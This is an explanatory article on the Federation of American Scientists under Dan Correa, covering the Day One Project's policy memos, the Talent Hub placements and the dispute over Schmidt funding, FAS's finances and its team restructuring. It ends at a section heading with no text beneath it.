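# The Federation of American Scientists under Dan Correa: leadership, reorganisation and the turn to AI policy

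## What was the Federation of American Scientists, and how did Dan Correa come to lead it?

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonpartisan science policy nonprofit in Washington, D.C. Scientists from the project that built the atomic bomb founded it in 1945. By the 2010s it was a small office known for counting the world's nuclear weapons and fighting government secrecy. Dan Correa, a lawyer and economist who had worked on innovation policy in the Obama White House, joined in 2019 to start the Day One Project. He became acting president in January 2021 and chief executive later that year, and he still leads FAS at the end of 2026. In that time FAS has grown much larger. It writes proposals for federal agencies and Congress, places experts in government and works on artificial intelligence.

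### From the bomb project to a small Washington office

The founders had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the bombs used on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of them at its sites in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Los Alamos, New Mexico. The Federation of American Scientists now describes them as researchers "deeply concerned about the use of science for malice". They formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists on 30 November 1945. Five weeks later they changed "Atomic" to "American", which could also cover scientists from other disciplines.

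Their first fight was over who would control atomic energy in the United States. The May-Johnson bill, then before Congress, would have given the military most of the control over both weapons and research. Members set up in Washington, wrote to representatives and senators against the bill, and worked with sympathetic congressmen on an alternative. Congress passed that alternative, the McMahon Act, in 1946, putting a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge. The founders never achieved their larger aim, international control of the bomb.

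By 1948 the federation had twenty local associations and 2,500 members, but it later shrank. In 1969 its budget was about $7,000 and volunteers did most of the work. The federation's gala programme credits the biologist Maxine Singer and her husband Daniel, who was acting executive secretary throughout the 1960s, with keeping it "alive and functioning". Jeremy Stone became president in 1970 and was the only employee for five years. From the mid-1980s the federation relied less on famous scientists and more on paid analysts and journalists, and by the 1990s it had a staff of about a dozen.

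Two projects made this later FAS well known. From 1991 Steven Aftergood ran the Project on Government Secrecy, which published official documents that were hard or impossible to get elsewhere, including the reports that the Congressional Research Service writes for members of Congress. Hans Kristensen's Nuclear Information Project estimates the size of each country's nuclear arsenal from open sources and publishes the counts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Both projects did their own research and published the results. Charles Ferguson described the mission in similar terms when he stepped down as president after seven years. In *Special Message from FAS President Charles Ferguson* (2017), he wrote that FAS existed to supply scientific analysis that would "reduce catastrophic threats against our world and increase openness in government".

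FAS spent about $1.4 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2017, which is enough for a handful of specialists but far too little to cover science policy as a whole.

Some of the broadening began before Correa became president. His predecessor, Ali Nouri, was a molecular biologist who had spent nearly a decade as an adviser in the Senate. According to the biography in the Department of Energy's *Statement by Secretary Granholm on President Biden's Nomination of Dr. Ali Nouri* (2021), FAS under Nouri worked on infectious disease, energy and innovation as well as weapons of mass destruction, and took on misinformation about COVID-19 during the pandemic. Nouri was also president when Correa joined FAS, bringing the project that would change it most.

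### What Correa had done before

Correa came from innovation policy, a field with little connection to arms control. The Federation of American Scientists' staff page *Daniel Correa* lists a law degree and a master's in economics from Yale, and a spell as the first employee of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He also had a partisan past. In 2008 he was deputy director of Obama's get-out-the-vote operation in Florida, according to the Institute for Progress' biography *Dan Correa*. (The Institute for Progress is another Washington think tank on science and innovation, and Correa sits on its board.)

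In 2014–15, Correa joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) through a fellowship from FUSE Corps, an organisation that brings professionals into government. OSTP advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across agencies. He told FUSE in December 2021 that he had never worked in government before and that the fellowship "set the trajectory for everything I've done since". He rose to Assistant Director for Innovation Policy and led the writing of Obama's 2015 innovation strategy. His official biographies say he worked for the administration for four years, but if the fellowship was his first government job, the true figure is probably nearer three, since Obama left office in January 2017.

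Correa came away from OSTP seeing officials as short of time. For a policymaker, "everything moves really quickly and you need lots and lots of help", he said in a March 2022 interview with Luminary Labs, *Science, infrastructure, and American innovation*. In his view, somebody in government still has to work out whether to pursue a policy idea through legislation, regulation, procurement or some other tool, and a paper that leaves this to the reader will probably go nowhere. He told FUSE that the work was like a startup's, because a young company talks to customers to find out whether anyone wants its product, and "our customers are policymakers". He described that customer to Luminary Labs as a staff member inside an agency "whose name will never be public".

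He tried parts of this approach twice before joining FAS. In 2017 he founded the Federal Innovation Council at the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit concerned with the federal workforce, and built it into a forum for senior officials who wanted their agencies to use technology better. He then ran the Technology and Public Policy Project at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, which recruited technical and policy experts to write proposals that a government could act on. The two projects gave him an audience in government and a group of outside authors, both of which the Day One Project needed.

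### The Day One Project

Correa joined FAS in 2019 to start it. In a 2024 FAS post, he recalled that the pitch was for his team to give the winner of the 2020 election 100 science and technology proposals, ready to use on the first day in office in January 2021.

The timing was deliberate because a new administration sets its agenda and fills its posts within a few months. Correa thought that an idea would advance faster if it was shaped for that window, the first of three hypotheses he later set out for Luminary Labs. The second was that good ideas often come from people whom officials would never think to ask, so he built the project as a platform for outsiders "rather than as a think tank for our own ideas". The third was that officials would act on a proposal only if it explained in detail how to carry it out, so the project settled on short memos heavy with practical steps. He said that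 the team did not know at first whether anybody would respond.

InfluenceWatch's *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)* dates the public launch, held at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington, to 23 January 2020. Luminary Labs, a consulting firm whose chief executive attended, describes in *Today's policy, tomorrow's reality* an initial set of 15 ideas and a call for more, open until 6 February to people who had never considered themselves "part of policymaking before".

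Philanthropy paid for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *About the Day One Project* names eight partners:

- Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy
- the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation
- the Gordon & Betty Moore Foundation
- the Kavli Foundation
- the Ford Foundation
- the Lemelson Foundation
- the Chan Zuckerberg Foundation
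- Craig Newmark Philanthropies

According to InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, the project had more than twenty funders, and Schmidt Futures was closely involved from the start. Two senior people from Schmidt Futures, Tom Kalil and Kumar Garg, spoke at the launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fireside Chat* (2020), a recording from that day, confirms Garg's presence. Kalil had been a deputy director of OSTP under Obama, so the project drew on people Correa could reach through his time at the White House, as well as on what he had learned there.

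InfluenceWatch also describes the project's purpose differently, as filling science and technology posts in the executive branch. That description has some support. The project held workshops with more than 250 veteran policymakers, asking them for proposals and lessons from past administrations, and also which technical staff the agencies would need. But the accounts from January 2020 focus on policy ideas, so staffing looks like a second aim that grew later.

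The project was nonpartisan in its aims. In September 2020, six weeks before the election, its leadership council published an opinion piece in Scientific American. *The Next Administration Must Get Science and Technology Policy Right* called on either Donald Trump or Joe Biden to make science and technology a core priority. But six of the nine signatories had served under Obama or on his council of science advisers, including the co-chair John Holdren, who had been Obama's science adviser and the head of OSTP. The other three had Republican connections. Susan Eisenhower, the other co-chair, had sat on an Energy Department advisory board under George W. Bush; Ryan Costello had been a Republican congressman; and Deborah Wince-Smith had worked at OSTP under Ronald Reagan and in the Commerce Department under George H.W. Bush.

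That tilt mattered once Biden won. Both of his Senate-confirmed OSTP directors, Eric Lander and then Arati Prabhakar, had signed that piece as members of the council. On 15 January 2021, five days before the inauguration, Biden wrote to Lander with questions about the future of American science, and the Day One Project took the letter as an invitation. Aftergood reported for the Federation of American Scientists on 1 March that the project had sent back detailed proposals the week before. It answered the question about the lessons of the pandemic with a plan for a health research agency modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Two contributors, Geoffrey Ling and Michael Stebbins, had already made the case for such an agency in a Day One memo. This was close to the original pitch, since the project had an idea ready when a new administration asked for one. But this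 administration was sympathetic, and a Trump victory would have been a harder test of the claim that the project's ideas could serve either side.

### The 2021 succession

The same change of administration opened the top job at FAS. Nouri left in January 2021 for the Department of Energy, where he became second in command of the office that deals with Congress and the states. In April Biden nominated him to run it. Correa became acting president and, for the time being, continued to direct the Day One Project.

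The board of trustees then gave him the job permanently, with the title of chief executive officer, most likely between July and September 2021. FAS's announcement is undated, but in its news archive it comes after an article on a Senate hearing of late April 2021 and before a release on organ donation that quotes a letter of 19 July. A third party's copy of the Day One Project's "about" page still lists Correa as acting president, and identifiers in that copy encode a creation time of 30 June, though staff pages can lag behind events. He had the new title by 12 October, when *FAS Welcomes Expanded Leadership in Science, Technology, Education, & Talent* (2021) quoted him as chief executive, referred to a "recent leadership transition" and named his deputy Joshua Schoop as the new director of the Day One Project.

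In the Federation of American Scientists' announcement, *FAS Announces Selection of Daniel Correa to Serve as Chief Executive Officer*, the board's chair and vice chair, Gilman Louie and Rosina Bierbaum, explained the choice by saying they were "enormously proud" of what Correa had done with the Day One Project. The board chose someone who had spent two years building a programme on a different model, rather than a scientist with a background in security, as FAS leaders usually were. His responsibilities included the budget, management and "shaping the organization's vision".

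Correa spoke of continuing the founders' work "while evolving to meet a range of today's pressing challenges". His examples were biological and public health threats, a competitive technical workforce, and climate change, but not artificial intelligence.

Aftergood, who had run the secrecy project for thirty years, endorsed the appointment in the press release. He said FAS had "always been an 'idea factory'" and that under Correa it would "extend and expand that problem-solving tradition". This is weak evidence of how the older staff felt, because people rarely express doubts in a press release and the secrecy project ended that same year. It does show that FAS wanted people to see the change as a continuation of its earlier work. The history gives that view some support, since the founders of 1945 had also gone to Washington to get a particular bill passed. It fits the FAS of the 2010s less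 well, because publishing arsenal counts and newly released documents informed readers but did not recommend actions to specific officials.

In March 2022 Correa told Luminary Labs that FAS would remain a source of expertise on nonproliferation but was now also working on "a longer list of deeply important societal challenges", including economic competitiveness, access to opportunity and high-skilled immigration. He called the people at FAS "policy entrepreneurs". FAS uses the term "policy entrepreneurship" for training experts to turn an idea into a specific government action and push for its adoption.

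## How does FAS get ideas and experts into the federal government?

FAS brings ideas into the federal government through the Day One Project's memos and experts through the Talent Hub, which places them inside agencies for limited terms. The placements became the subject of a political dispute in 2022, when reporters found that a technology billionaire's philanthropic venture was helping to pay for them.

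### How an idea becomes a memo

Anyone may submit an idea. FAS takes proposals all year through an Open Call, which its staff review monthly. It also runs "accelerators" and "sprints", in which a group of authors works on one topic to a set timetable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Turning big ideas into real-world impact* lists five things that an applicant must supply:

- a summary of the idea, with any research or data behind it
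- the problem it would address
- the reason to act now
- the decision-maker, and the steps that person would take
- what would become possible if the idea worked

The method differs most from academic writing in that it names the decision-maker. Lauren Shum, for instance, wrote a memo on lead pollution from aviation fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency can regulate such pollution only after formally finding that it endangers the public, so the agency had a definite first step. It issued that finding in October 2023. Writing for FAS in March 2024, Correa said the memo had helped lay the groundwork.

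Staff pick the ideas they find most compelling, and FAS gives some subjects priority. In late 2026 its Open Call priority was the research system, including faster ways to fund science, better checks on published results and the recruitment of researchers from abroad.

Authors then work with FAS staff for 4 to 12 weeks, usually for a few hours a week. At a minimum they exchange drafts and comments in writing, and some programmes also require training. The accelerators are more like a course. *Day One Project X National Science Policy Network* describes a nine-week accelerator meant to give early-career researchers practice in taking an idea through to a result. One graduate of a nine-week accelerator recalled testing ideas on the other participants and on "seasoned policymakers". By Correa's count, FAS had run 18 accelerators by March 2024, with 183 participants and 132 memos and recommendations.

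The finished memo explains a challenge, an opportunity and a plan of action. An earlier guide for authors, the Federation of American Scientists' *Day One Project*, limited memos to 1,000 words, or two to three pages. Authors evidently exceeded that limit, since the four newest memos on the same web page in January 2025 had listed reading times of 6 to 12 minutes, and 12 minutes at an ordinary pace is closer to 3,000 words.

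FAS promises that after publishing a memo it will connect the authors with "idea customers", meaning officials or staff who could help carry out the proposal. This stage is much less standardised than the writing because it depends on who holds office and what they are working on at the time. FAS advises authors to build relationships early, watch the political climate and revise as it changes. Correa considers the "policy entrepreneurs" willing to do this work more important than the memo format. In 2026 FAS opened a part-time fellowship for the work that comes after an idea is developed, starting with AI safety.

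FAS built the method for outside contributors, but its own employees now write Day One memos too. Zoë Brouns, for example, proposed "community navigators" to speed up the distribution of federal climate funding. FAS now also directs some proposals at state governments, and has published recommendations for Colorado on data centres, farming and a shortage of doctors.

### The case of ARPA-H

Looking back on the project's results in 2024, Correa first named the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds high-risk medical research. Geoffrey Ling and Michael Stebbins had proposed a similar agency, which they called HARPA, in their Day One memo.

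The US government pays for basic research but relies largely on private companies to turn the results into treatments, and companies will not do this where they see too little profit. Ling and Stebbins wanted their agency to fill this gap by building "platform technologies", tools that could serve many treatments at once.

After the memo, Biden proposed the agency in 2021. He requested $6.5 billion for a body inside the National Institutes of Health, according to the journal article *ARPA-H* (2021). In June Eric Lander, by then director of OSTP, presented the plan to the institutes' advisers, according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*. In October Representative Anna Eshoo introduced a bill to set up the agency within the health department. Her subcommittee held a hearing on 8 February 2022, according to the AAMC's *Energy and Commerce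 Subcommittee Holds Hearing on ARPA-H Proposal*, and Ling testified. In May the full committee approved a bill making ARPA-H an independent agency within the department, according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H, diversity in clinical trials bills advance through committee* (2022). By March 2024 the agency was running and had received more than $2.5 billion.

The Federation of American Scientists gave Ling's Day One memo too much credit when it announced, on the morning of the hearing, that he had "first called for" the agency there two years earlier. The encyclopedia article *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health* traces the HARPA proposal to the Suzanne Wright Foundation, which put it forward in 2017 with pancreatic cancer as a main target. Ling and Stebbins supported the foundation's campaign before they wrote for FAS. Biden was promoting the idea as a candidate in August 2019, months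 before the Day One Project's public launch. Other groups were also pressing him. In the *HARPA Support Letter* (2021), a set of research advocates urged him to create the agency under its older name.

The proposal already had a name, a sponsor and a presidential candidate behind it. FAS can fairly claim that it got a detailed version written and put it in front of the new administration within weeks of the inauguration. It is hard to say whether the agency would have turned out differently without that. Ling and Stebbins had both worked in the Obama White House and could probably have reached Biden's staff on their own, so ARPA-H is poor evidence for Correa's idea that the project would find people whom officials would never think to ask.

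According to the earlier Day One page, the project "inspired over $2.6 billion in federal investment". That total probably includes ARPA-H, which would account for nearly all of it, so the claim depends largely on how much credit the project deserves for the agency.

### How the Talent Hub places people

Through the Talent Hub, a federal employee who needs technical help can submit a position, and FAS may agree to pay for all or part of it. The expert who fills it, called an Impact Fellow, works alongside career staff on what FAS's *People are Policy* calls a "tour of service". The hub also advises agencies on how to use the hiring powers they already have.

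The fellowship began in March 2021. Its first fellow, John Whitmer, had spent more than 20 years in education technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *I've always been around people who make a living by caring* describes his work for the director of the Education Department's research arm, where he studied whether AI could score a national school test. Other fellows worked on clean energy at the Department of Energy and on immigration policy at US Citizenship and Immigration Services.

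FAS uses several federal hiring mechanisms. The important one here is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which Congress passed mainly to strengthen state and local government. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) shows that federal experts at first went to help states and cities, but within about five years federal agencies were using the law to staff themselves.

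An IPA assignment is in effect a loan of staff. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the government's personnel office (OPM), sets out the steps. The agency first certifies that the nonprofit is eligible. The expert must have worked for the nonprofit in a career position for at least 90 days. The agency and the nonprofit then make a written agreement covering the goals, pay, supervision and relevant conflict-of-interest laws. The assignment can last up to two years, and the agency may extend it by two more. It ends at once if the expert leaves the nonprofit.

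The two organisations negotiate how to split the cost. The agency may pay all, some or none of it, and OPM's rule of thumb is that the side that benefits more should pay more. An agency can therefore get an expert for free if a nonprofit pays the salary. Companies cannot sponsor assignments, which is why the legal form of FAS's donors came to matter.

The written agreement settles who supervises the expert. The expert may lead a project and assign work to federal employees, but may not rate their performance or discipline them. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found in *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) that OPM's written guidance did not fully explain these limits, and that OPM lacked the data to know how often agencies used the programme. The four agencies GAO examined used it for less than 1% of their civilian staff, but Cui and colleagues found that people on assignment filled nearly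 one in eight full-time posts at the National Science Foundation in 2022.

People on assignment must follow many of the ethics laws that bind federal employees. They may not represent outsiders in government matters, or take part in a matter that affects their own finances or those of their immediate family, their partner or an organisation with which they are connected. For an Impact Fellow, that organisation is FAS. Another law on OPM's list forbids outside pay for government work, although the programme lets the home employer keep paying a salary. OPM's summary does not mention the donors who give FAS the money for salaries, and much of the argument that followed was about them.

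### The dispute over Schmidt's money

On 28 March 2022 Alex Thompson of Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, one of the Day One Project's original funders, had indirectly paid the salaries of at least two OSTP employees, including Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Biden. In an August 2021 email, OSTP official Elaine Ho wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff and that he would join as a Day One fellow. Senator Chuck Grassley (2023) later included these details in a letter to OSTP. After six weeks Aidinoff became OSTP's acting chief of staff and his fellowship ended.

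The worry was that Eric Schmidt held stakes in AI and defence companies while OSTP helped to shape AI policy. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that the arrangement added to his already significant influence over federal AI policy. Rachel Wallace, OSTP's former general counsel, filed a whistleblower complaint about possible conflicts of interest.

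Schmidt Futures replied the same day in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), denying any undue influence and calling itself "just one of 20 organizations or initiatives" contributing to the Talent Hub's fund. It said that a neutral party distributed the money according to agencies' needs and that Schmidt Futures had no control over particular appointments. It also said that OSTP made its own hiring and policy decisions and had used pooled philanthropic money for staff for more than 25 years.

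Part of that answer is hard to reconcile with Ho's email. She named Schmidt Futures as the source of money for one particular person, which is not how a neutrally managed pooled fund would normally work. But by her account, the Energy Department had secured the money. The email is evidence that a donor agreed to pay for someone the government wanted, though not that the donor chose him.

Thompson reported in Politico on 22 December that Schmidt was helping, through FAS, to fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden administration officials. He also wrote that White House officials had sometimes treated FAS and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable. The same week, a watchdog group published the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, which counted at least 24 fellows.

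That count appears to come from 22 people on FAS's public roster and two whose names FAS had removed. One of the two, Jonathan Lipman, worked at the General Services Administration while on the staff of Schmidt Futures. His name was on the roster on 23 March 2022 and gone by 29 March, the day after Politico's first story. The Tech Transparency Project took this as a sign of concealment. The timing is suspicious, but FAS later removed the name of another fellow who had no known link to Schmidt, so ordinary turnover could also explain Lipman's removal.

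The group found personal ties to Schmidt for only a few of the 24. Whitmer advised Schmidt Futures and had appeared elsewhere as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow", and Lisa Einstein had recently held a Schmidt Futures fellowship. The group linked most of the others to Schmidt because they worked on subjects in which he had investments. He invested so widely in technology and energy that the same would be true of people in many government science posts.

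The evidence of closeness between the organisations was stronger. Gilman Louie, who chaired FAS's board, had served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence when Schmidt chaired it, and was leading an investment fund that Schmidt backed. Schmidt Futures also paid for a Day One effort to rethink the Pentagon's budgeting, whose planned products included lists of candidates for a government commission and its staff. A donor was therefore paying for work on who should get public posts, although officials still made the appointments.

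Michelle Kuppersmith, director of the Tech Transparency Project's parent organisation, the Campaign for Accountability, went further. She said in its *TTP Report* (2022) that Schmidt was "effectively paying the salaries of government employees who can influence policies that enrich him". The funding and the placements are well documented. Ho's email ties Schmidt's money to a particular salary, but for most fellows the published evidence shows only that he was one of several donors to the programme that placed them. None of these accounts identifies a decision that a fellow changed to suit him. The watchdog pointed to Day One proposals that resembled Schmidt's projects, including one for a technology fund that would cost $5 billion a year for ten years. This is weak evidence of control, because people who already agree about technology policy will often fund and write similar proposals.

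According to FAS's public description of the Talent Hub, agencies propose the positions, which supports the more innocent reading. But an agency that knows where the money comes from may ask for the kinds of experts the donor is likely to support, without being told to.

Grassley took the matter up on 10 January 2023, when he asked OSTP for six sets of records by 24 January. They included a list of everyone serving there under the IPA, their assignment agreements and all communications with FAS and Schmidt Futures. COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science research, reports in *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows* that he wrote to ten departments, agencies and offices in all. It doubted that the inquiry would get far while Democrats held the Senate. It may have been right, because none of the ten appears to have published a reply.

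The legal scholars Cui and colleagues share Grassley's unease about outside employers paying people who help to govern, but argue that the risk depends heavily on the job. They see few problems with an expert who evaluates a programme part-time, but many with someone who exercises the powers of a senior office. By that standard, Whitmer's work on test scoring was a fairly ordinary use of the law. Aidinoff's case raises more concern because he moved so quickly into a leadership post, though his FAS fellowship had ended by then. The scholars recommend that department heads approve some senior assignments and that agencies publish more about them, which would have answered several of Grassley's questions in advance.

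### The Talent Hub since January 2025

At least one fellow, Keana Kaleikini, stayed on after Donald Trump returned to office. She had joined the health department in February 2024 to work on environmental and public health policy, and served until May 2025. In posts marking its 80th anniversary that year, FAS said more than 100 Impact Fellows had served in the federal government.

FAS also began to host experts itself. In 2025, its first group of senior fellows spent six months developing policy proposals in their fields. Correa told FAS that this was "leaning into the reality of the present moment". FAS and Georgetown University also created fellowships for nine people with federal government experience, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Georgetown Federal Alumni Fellows and Digital Service Alumni Fellows*.

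The hub now also recruits for posts outside federal agencies. In spring 2026, FAS was seeking a mid-career scientist or engineer to work in the office of a member of Congress. It has also advertised 24-month state posts, including one in a state labour department (*Director of Emerging Tech Workforce and Inclusive Growth Fellow*).

By mid-2026 FAS was planning to merge its two routes into government, the Day One Project and the Talent Hub, into a single programme that would produce policy ideas and train the experts to carry them out. In *Director, Fellowships and Products*, FAS advertised for someone to combine the two, place people with federal and state agencies, congressional committees and civil society groups, and help raise money for the programme.

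## How did FAS grow under Correa, and how is it organised now?

FAS spent $1.6 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2019, around the time Correa arrived, and $27.2 million five years later. Much of the new money paid for fellows who worked inside federal agencies, so the group that writes policy grew less than total spending did. FAS now has five subject teams alongside the Day One Project, and only one of them, Global Risk, continues the nuclear work FAS was once known for.

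### Revenue and spending

ProPublica's *Federation Of American Scientists* collects financial figures from FAS's Form 990s, the public tax returns that US nonprofits file each year. FAS's fiscal year (FY) ends on 30 June and is named for the year in which it ends, so Correa became acting president halfway through FY2021.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
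| FY2019 | $2.2m | $1.6m | $5.9m |
| FY2020 | $6.8m | $2.9m | $9.1m |
| FY2021 | $3.6m | $4.9m | $7.9m |
| FY2022 | $28.9m | $8.4m | $28.3m |
| FY2023 | $11.5m | $18.3m | $21.5m |
| FY2024 | $29.4m | $27.2m | $31.7m |

FAS has also filed a return for FY2025. Charity Navigator's *Federation of American Scientists* uses it to rate the organisation's governance but does not give revenue or spending.

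Spending rose every year. Revenue swung widely, partly because a US nonprofit must count an unconditional grant as revenue when the donor promises it, even if the money is meant to cover several years of work. FY2022 fits this pattern, with revenue exceeding spending by $20.5 million. *FAS Annual Report 2023* put new commitments in FY2023 at $51 million, 46% more than the year before, which implies about $35 million in FY2022. Most of that $35 million was evidently counted as revenue that year.

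In FY2023 the $51 million of commitments produced only $11.5 million of revenue. The commitments probably include a $39.1 million agreement with the Department of Agriculture (USDA), which is large enough to account for the difference. Nonprofits normally record this kind of federal money as revenue only as they spend it.

The FY2023 figure was also wrong. A new finance team found that FAS had recorded some contributions incorrectly that year, by a total of $7,997,654, according to the corrective plan in ProcurementExpress' *Finding 563872 (2024-002)* (2025). Judging by the returns, the error seems to have understated FAS's net assets. They rose by $10.2 million in FY2024 although the surplus was only $2.2 million, and the $8.0 million difference matches the correction. If all of it belongs to FY2023, revenue that year was about $19.5 million, and the apparent loss of $6.9 million was a surplus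 of about $1.1 million.

The auditors treated the error as a material weakness, meaning a flaw in financial controls serious enough to let a large mistake through. They had to audit FY2023 again, which made FAS more than two months late with its FY2024 federal filing. Management replied that it had found the error itself and that no further action was needed. It did find the error, which the previous year's audit had missed. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 395843* (2026) shows no findings for FY2025, which supports the claim that FAS had fixed the problem. The government accepted the FY2025 filing just within nine months of the end of the fiscal year.

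### Who pays, and for what

Grantable's *Federation of American Scientists*, a profile built from tax filings, lists 141 grants worth $53.7 million from 56 funders between 2020 and 2024. The largest funder by far was the Walton Family Foundation, set up by the family behind Walmart, which gave $18.4 million. This included a single $13 million grant in 2024 to expand and evaluate a project called the Community Funding Accelerator. That grant equals 44% of FAS's FY2024 revenue, though some of it may fall in another fiscal year.

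The next largest were the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, with $4.8 million in 17 grants, and the New Venture Fund, with one grant of $4.0 million in 2021. Together with Walton, they supplied half of the total. The Schmidts' own fund appears once, for $373,319, though money that Schmidt gave through intermediaries would not be listed under his name.

Donors restricted 99.6% of FAS's FY2023 funding to specific projects. The $31.7 million in net assets that FAS held a year later therefore probably offers little protection against shortfalls, because FAS cannot use a wildfire grant to cover a gap in nuclear research funding.

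The largest use of the money in FY2023 was the fellowships. Impala's *FEDERATION OF AMERICAN SCIENTISTS* gives the programme spending from that year's return:

- $10.5 million on federal fellowships, or 57% of all spending
- $2.2 million on fiscal sponsorship, or 12%
- $1.2 million on "government innovation", the forerunner of today's Government Capacity team

As a fiscal sponsor, FAS receives and manages money for projects that are not legal entities, so that donors can give to them as they would to a charity. It charges 7% for projects over $1 million and 10% for smaller ones. One sponsored project, FLi Sci, helps students from poor families or families without graduates to do scientific research. The project's revenue grew from about $65,000 to $330,000 in FY2023, which would have earned FAS $33,000 at the 10% rate. Sponsorship makes FAS's accounts look larger than its own work, but not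 by enough to explain FAS's growth.

The fellowships came to depend on one federal agreement. In May 2023 USDA agreed to pay FAS to recruit, train and employ 35 fellows who would help run its food supply programmes, according to HigherGov's *AM230100RFBCC001*. The agreement was worth $39.1 million, 72% of it from COVID-19 emergency funds, and was to last until the end of 2027. It covered travel and a subcontract for conferences as well as salaries.

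A federal agency was now paying FAS for the experts it received, which reversed the arrangement behind the 2022 dispute over donors. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 358091* (2025) puts federal spending in FY2024 at $4.16 million, about 15% of FAS's total, all from the USDA programme. In FY2025 the programme accounted for $7.05 million of the $7.19 million in federal spending.

Correa's pay also rose, from $208,481 in FY2022 to $581,221 in FY2023, then fell to $529,209 in FY2024, according to FAS's returns. These figures exclude benefits. Each return lists pay for the calendar year that ended within the fiscal year, so the FY2022 figure is for 2021, when he was acting president for at least half the year.

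### From programmes to teams

The Federation of American Scientists appointed its first new managers under Correa in October 2021. It promoted Schoop and hired Erica Goldman to direct science policy and Sara Schapiro, previously at the public broadcaster PBS, as its first director of education, workforce and talent. Jordan Mixter, already on the staff, took charge of operations and strategy.

FAS next hired people to handle the administrative work that growth had created. In *FAS Announces Additions to Leadership Team*, Correa introduced three people in new posts: Shannon Becks to run the fellowships, Manizha Nabieva as chief financial officer and Ginger Zielinskie as chief growth officer. FAS had therefore grown quickly without a chief financial officer, which may help to explain the accounting error. In 2025 it added its first chief science officer, Jedidah Isler, an astrophysicist who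 had worked at OSTP under Biden.

The FY2024 return, as Grantable reproduces it, lists eight major programmes:

- Global Risk
- Education and Workforce
- Science Policy Entrepreneurship and the Day One Project
- Emerging Technology
- Energy
- the Talent Hub
- Government Capacity
- Special Projects

By 2026 the issues menu on the Federation of American Scientists' *Careers* page listed Climate and Environment, Emerging Technology, Global Risk, Government Capacity, and State and Local Innovation, with the Day One Project shown beside them. Energy and education no longer had their own headings.

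FAS had planned for this sort of change. In its statement on Charity Navigator for FY2024, it described its subject areas as "flexible and fluid", so that it could adjust to new political leaders and priorities. That suits an organisation built around a method rather than a subject, but it also means that FAS can drop a subject when the politics or the funding changes.

Climate and Environment works mainly on wildfire and extreme heat. In July 2026 it published a heat agenda for state and local governments, with a database of more than 400 policies. Nearly 150 organisations and officials endorsed the agenda. Emerging Technology and Global Risk do most of FAS's work on AI.

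FAS gained its State and Local Innovation team in June 2025 by acquiring MetroLab Network, a nonprofit that connects universities with local governments. The team's largest product so far is the Civic Research Agenda of April 2026, an effort to learn what cities and counties want from researchers. The team held nine local workshops, helped run two national surveys and drew up 432 research questions. Housing was the top need. At the workshops, the team also found that academics worried about seeming too intellectual, while local officials worried about not seeming intellectual enough.

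### Government Capacity and the new centres

The Government Capacity programme works on how government operates, on the premise that a good policy can fail because an agency cannot hire the right people, spend money in the right way or learn from results. FAS's 2023 plans for the programme covered four areas: financial mechanisms, evidence, talent and culture.

In a proposal from that period, for example, FAS recommended that the Department of Energy set up a formal internal process for making "other transactions", which are agreements outside the usual rules for federal contracts and grants. The process would encourage companies to form consortia. New clean energy technologies often have no buyers, so companies hesitate to build them. The department could create demand through these agreements, which it already had the power to make. In September 2023 it issued guidance on using other transactions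 for clean energy.

FAS says in its annual report that its recommendations prompted the guidance. That is plausible, because FAS was working directly with the department's leadership and recruiting staff for it, but the claim rests on FAS's own account. The proposal is a good example of the team's approach, since it asked an agency to make better use of a power it already had, without waiting for Congress.

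FAS launched the Center for Regulatory Ingenuity, one of two newer bodies that extend the work, on 12 February 2026. That day, the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which had supported federal limits on emissions. FAS opposed the revocation. But it also argued, in *FAS Launches New "Center for Regulatory Ingenuity" to Modernize American Governance* (2026), that while laws such as the Clean Air Act were good at curbing industrial pollution, Congress did not design them to steer a whole economy towards clean technology.

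The centre is trying to work out what should replace that approach. It publishes essays on how to redesign regulation, and guides for officials who want to cut emissions while making electricity, housing and transport cheaper. The Hewlett Foundation's *Federation of American Scientists* page lists a grant for a "new vision of a regulatory state", which closely matches this purpose. In September 2026 the centre and ICLEI USA, a network of local governments, set up a council of ten local officials.

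FAS calls the project "transpartisan". One author from the free-market R Street Institute and another from the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute wrote an early essay that argues for putting costs first. But most of the other contributors came from environmental groups, universities or FAS itself, and they included Ali Zaidi, Biden's former climate adviser. The essays may help a future administration that already wants to act on climate change, but are less likely to persuade one that does not.

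The Data Policy Institute opened on 30 June 2026 in response to cuts in federal data programmes and the loss of the staff who ran them. Under Denice Ross, a former US chief data scientist, it tracks changes to federal datasets, collects examples of how people use them and urges users to tell officials what they need. It also aims to train more government staff in data policy. Its goal is to do more than restore what agencies used to collect, because response rates to surveys were already falling and older systems made it hard to combine data across agencies.

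Some of this work predates the institute. The Packard Foundation's *Federation of American Scientists* page lists $250,000 over 2025 and 2026 for America's Data Index, which monitors the datasets.

### What continued, and what ended

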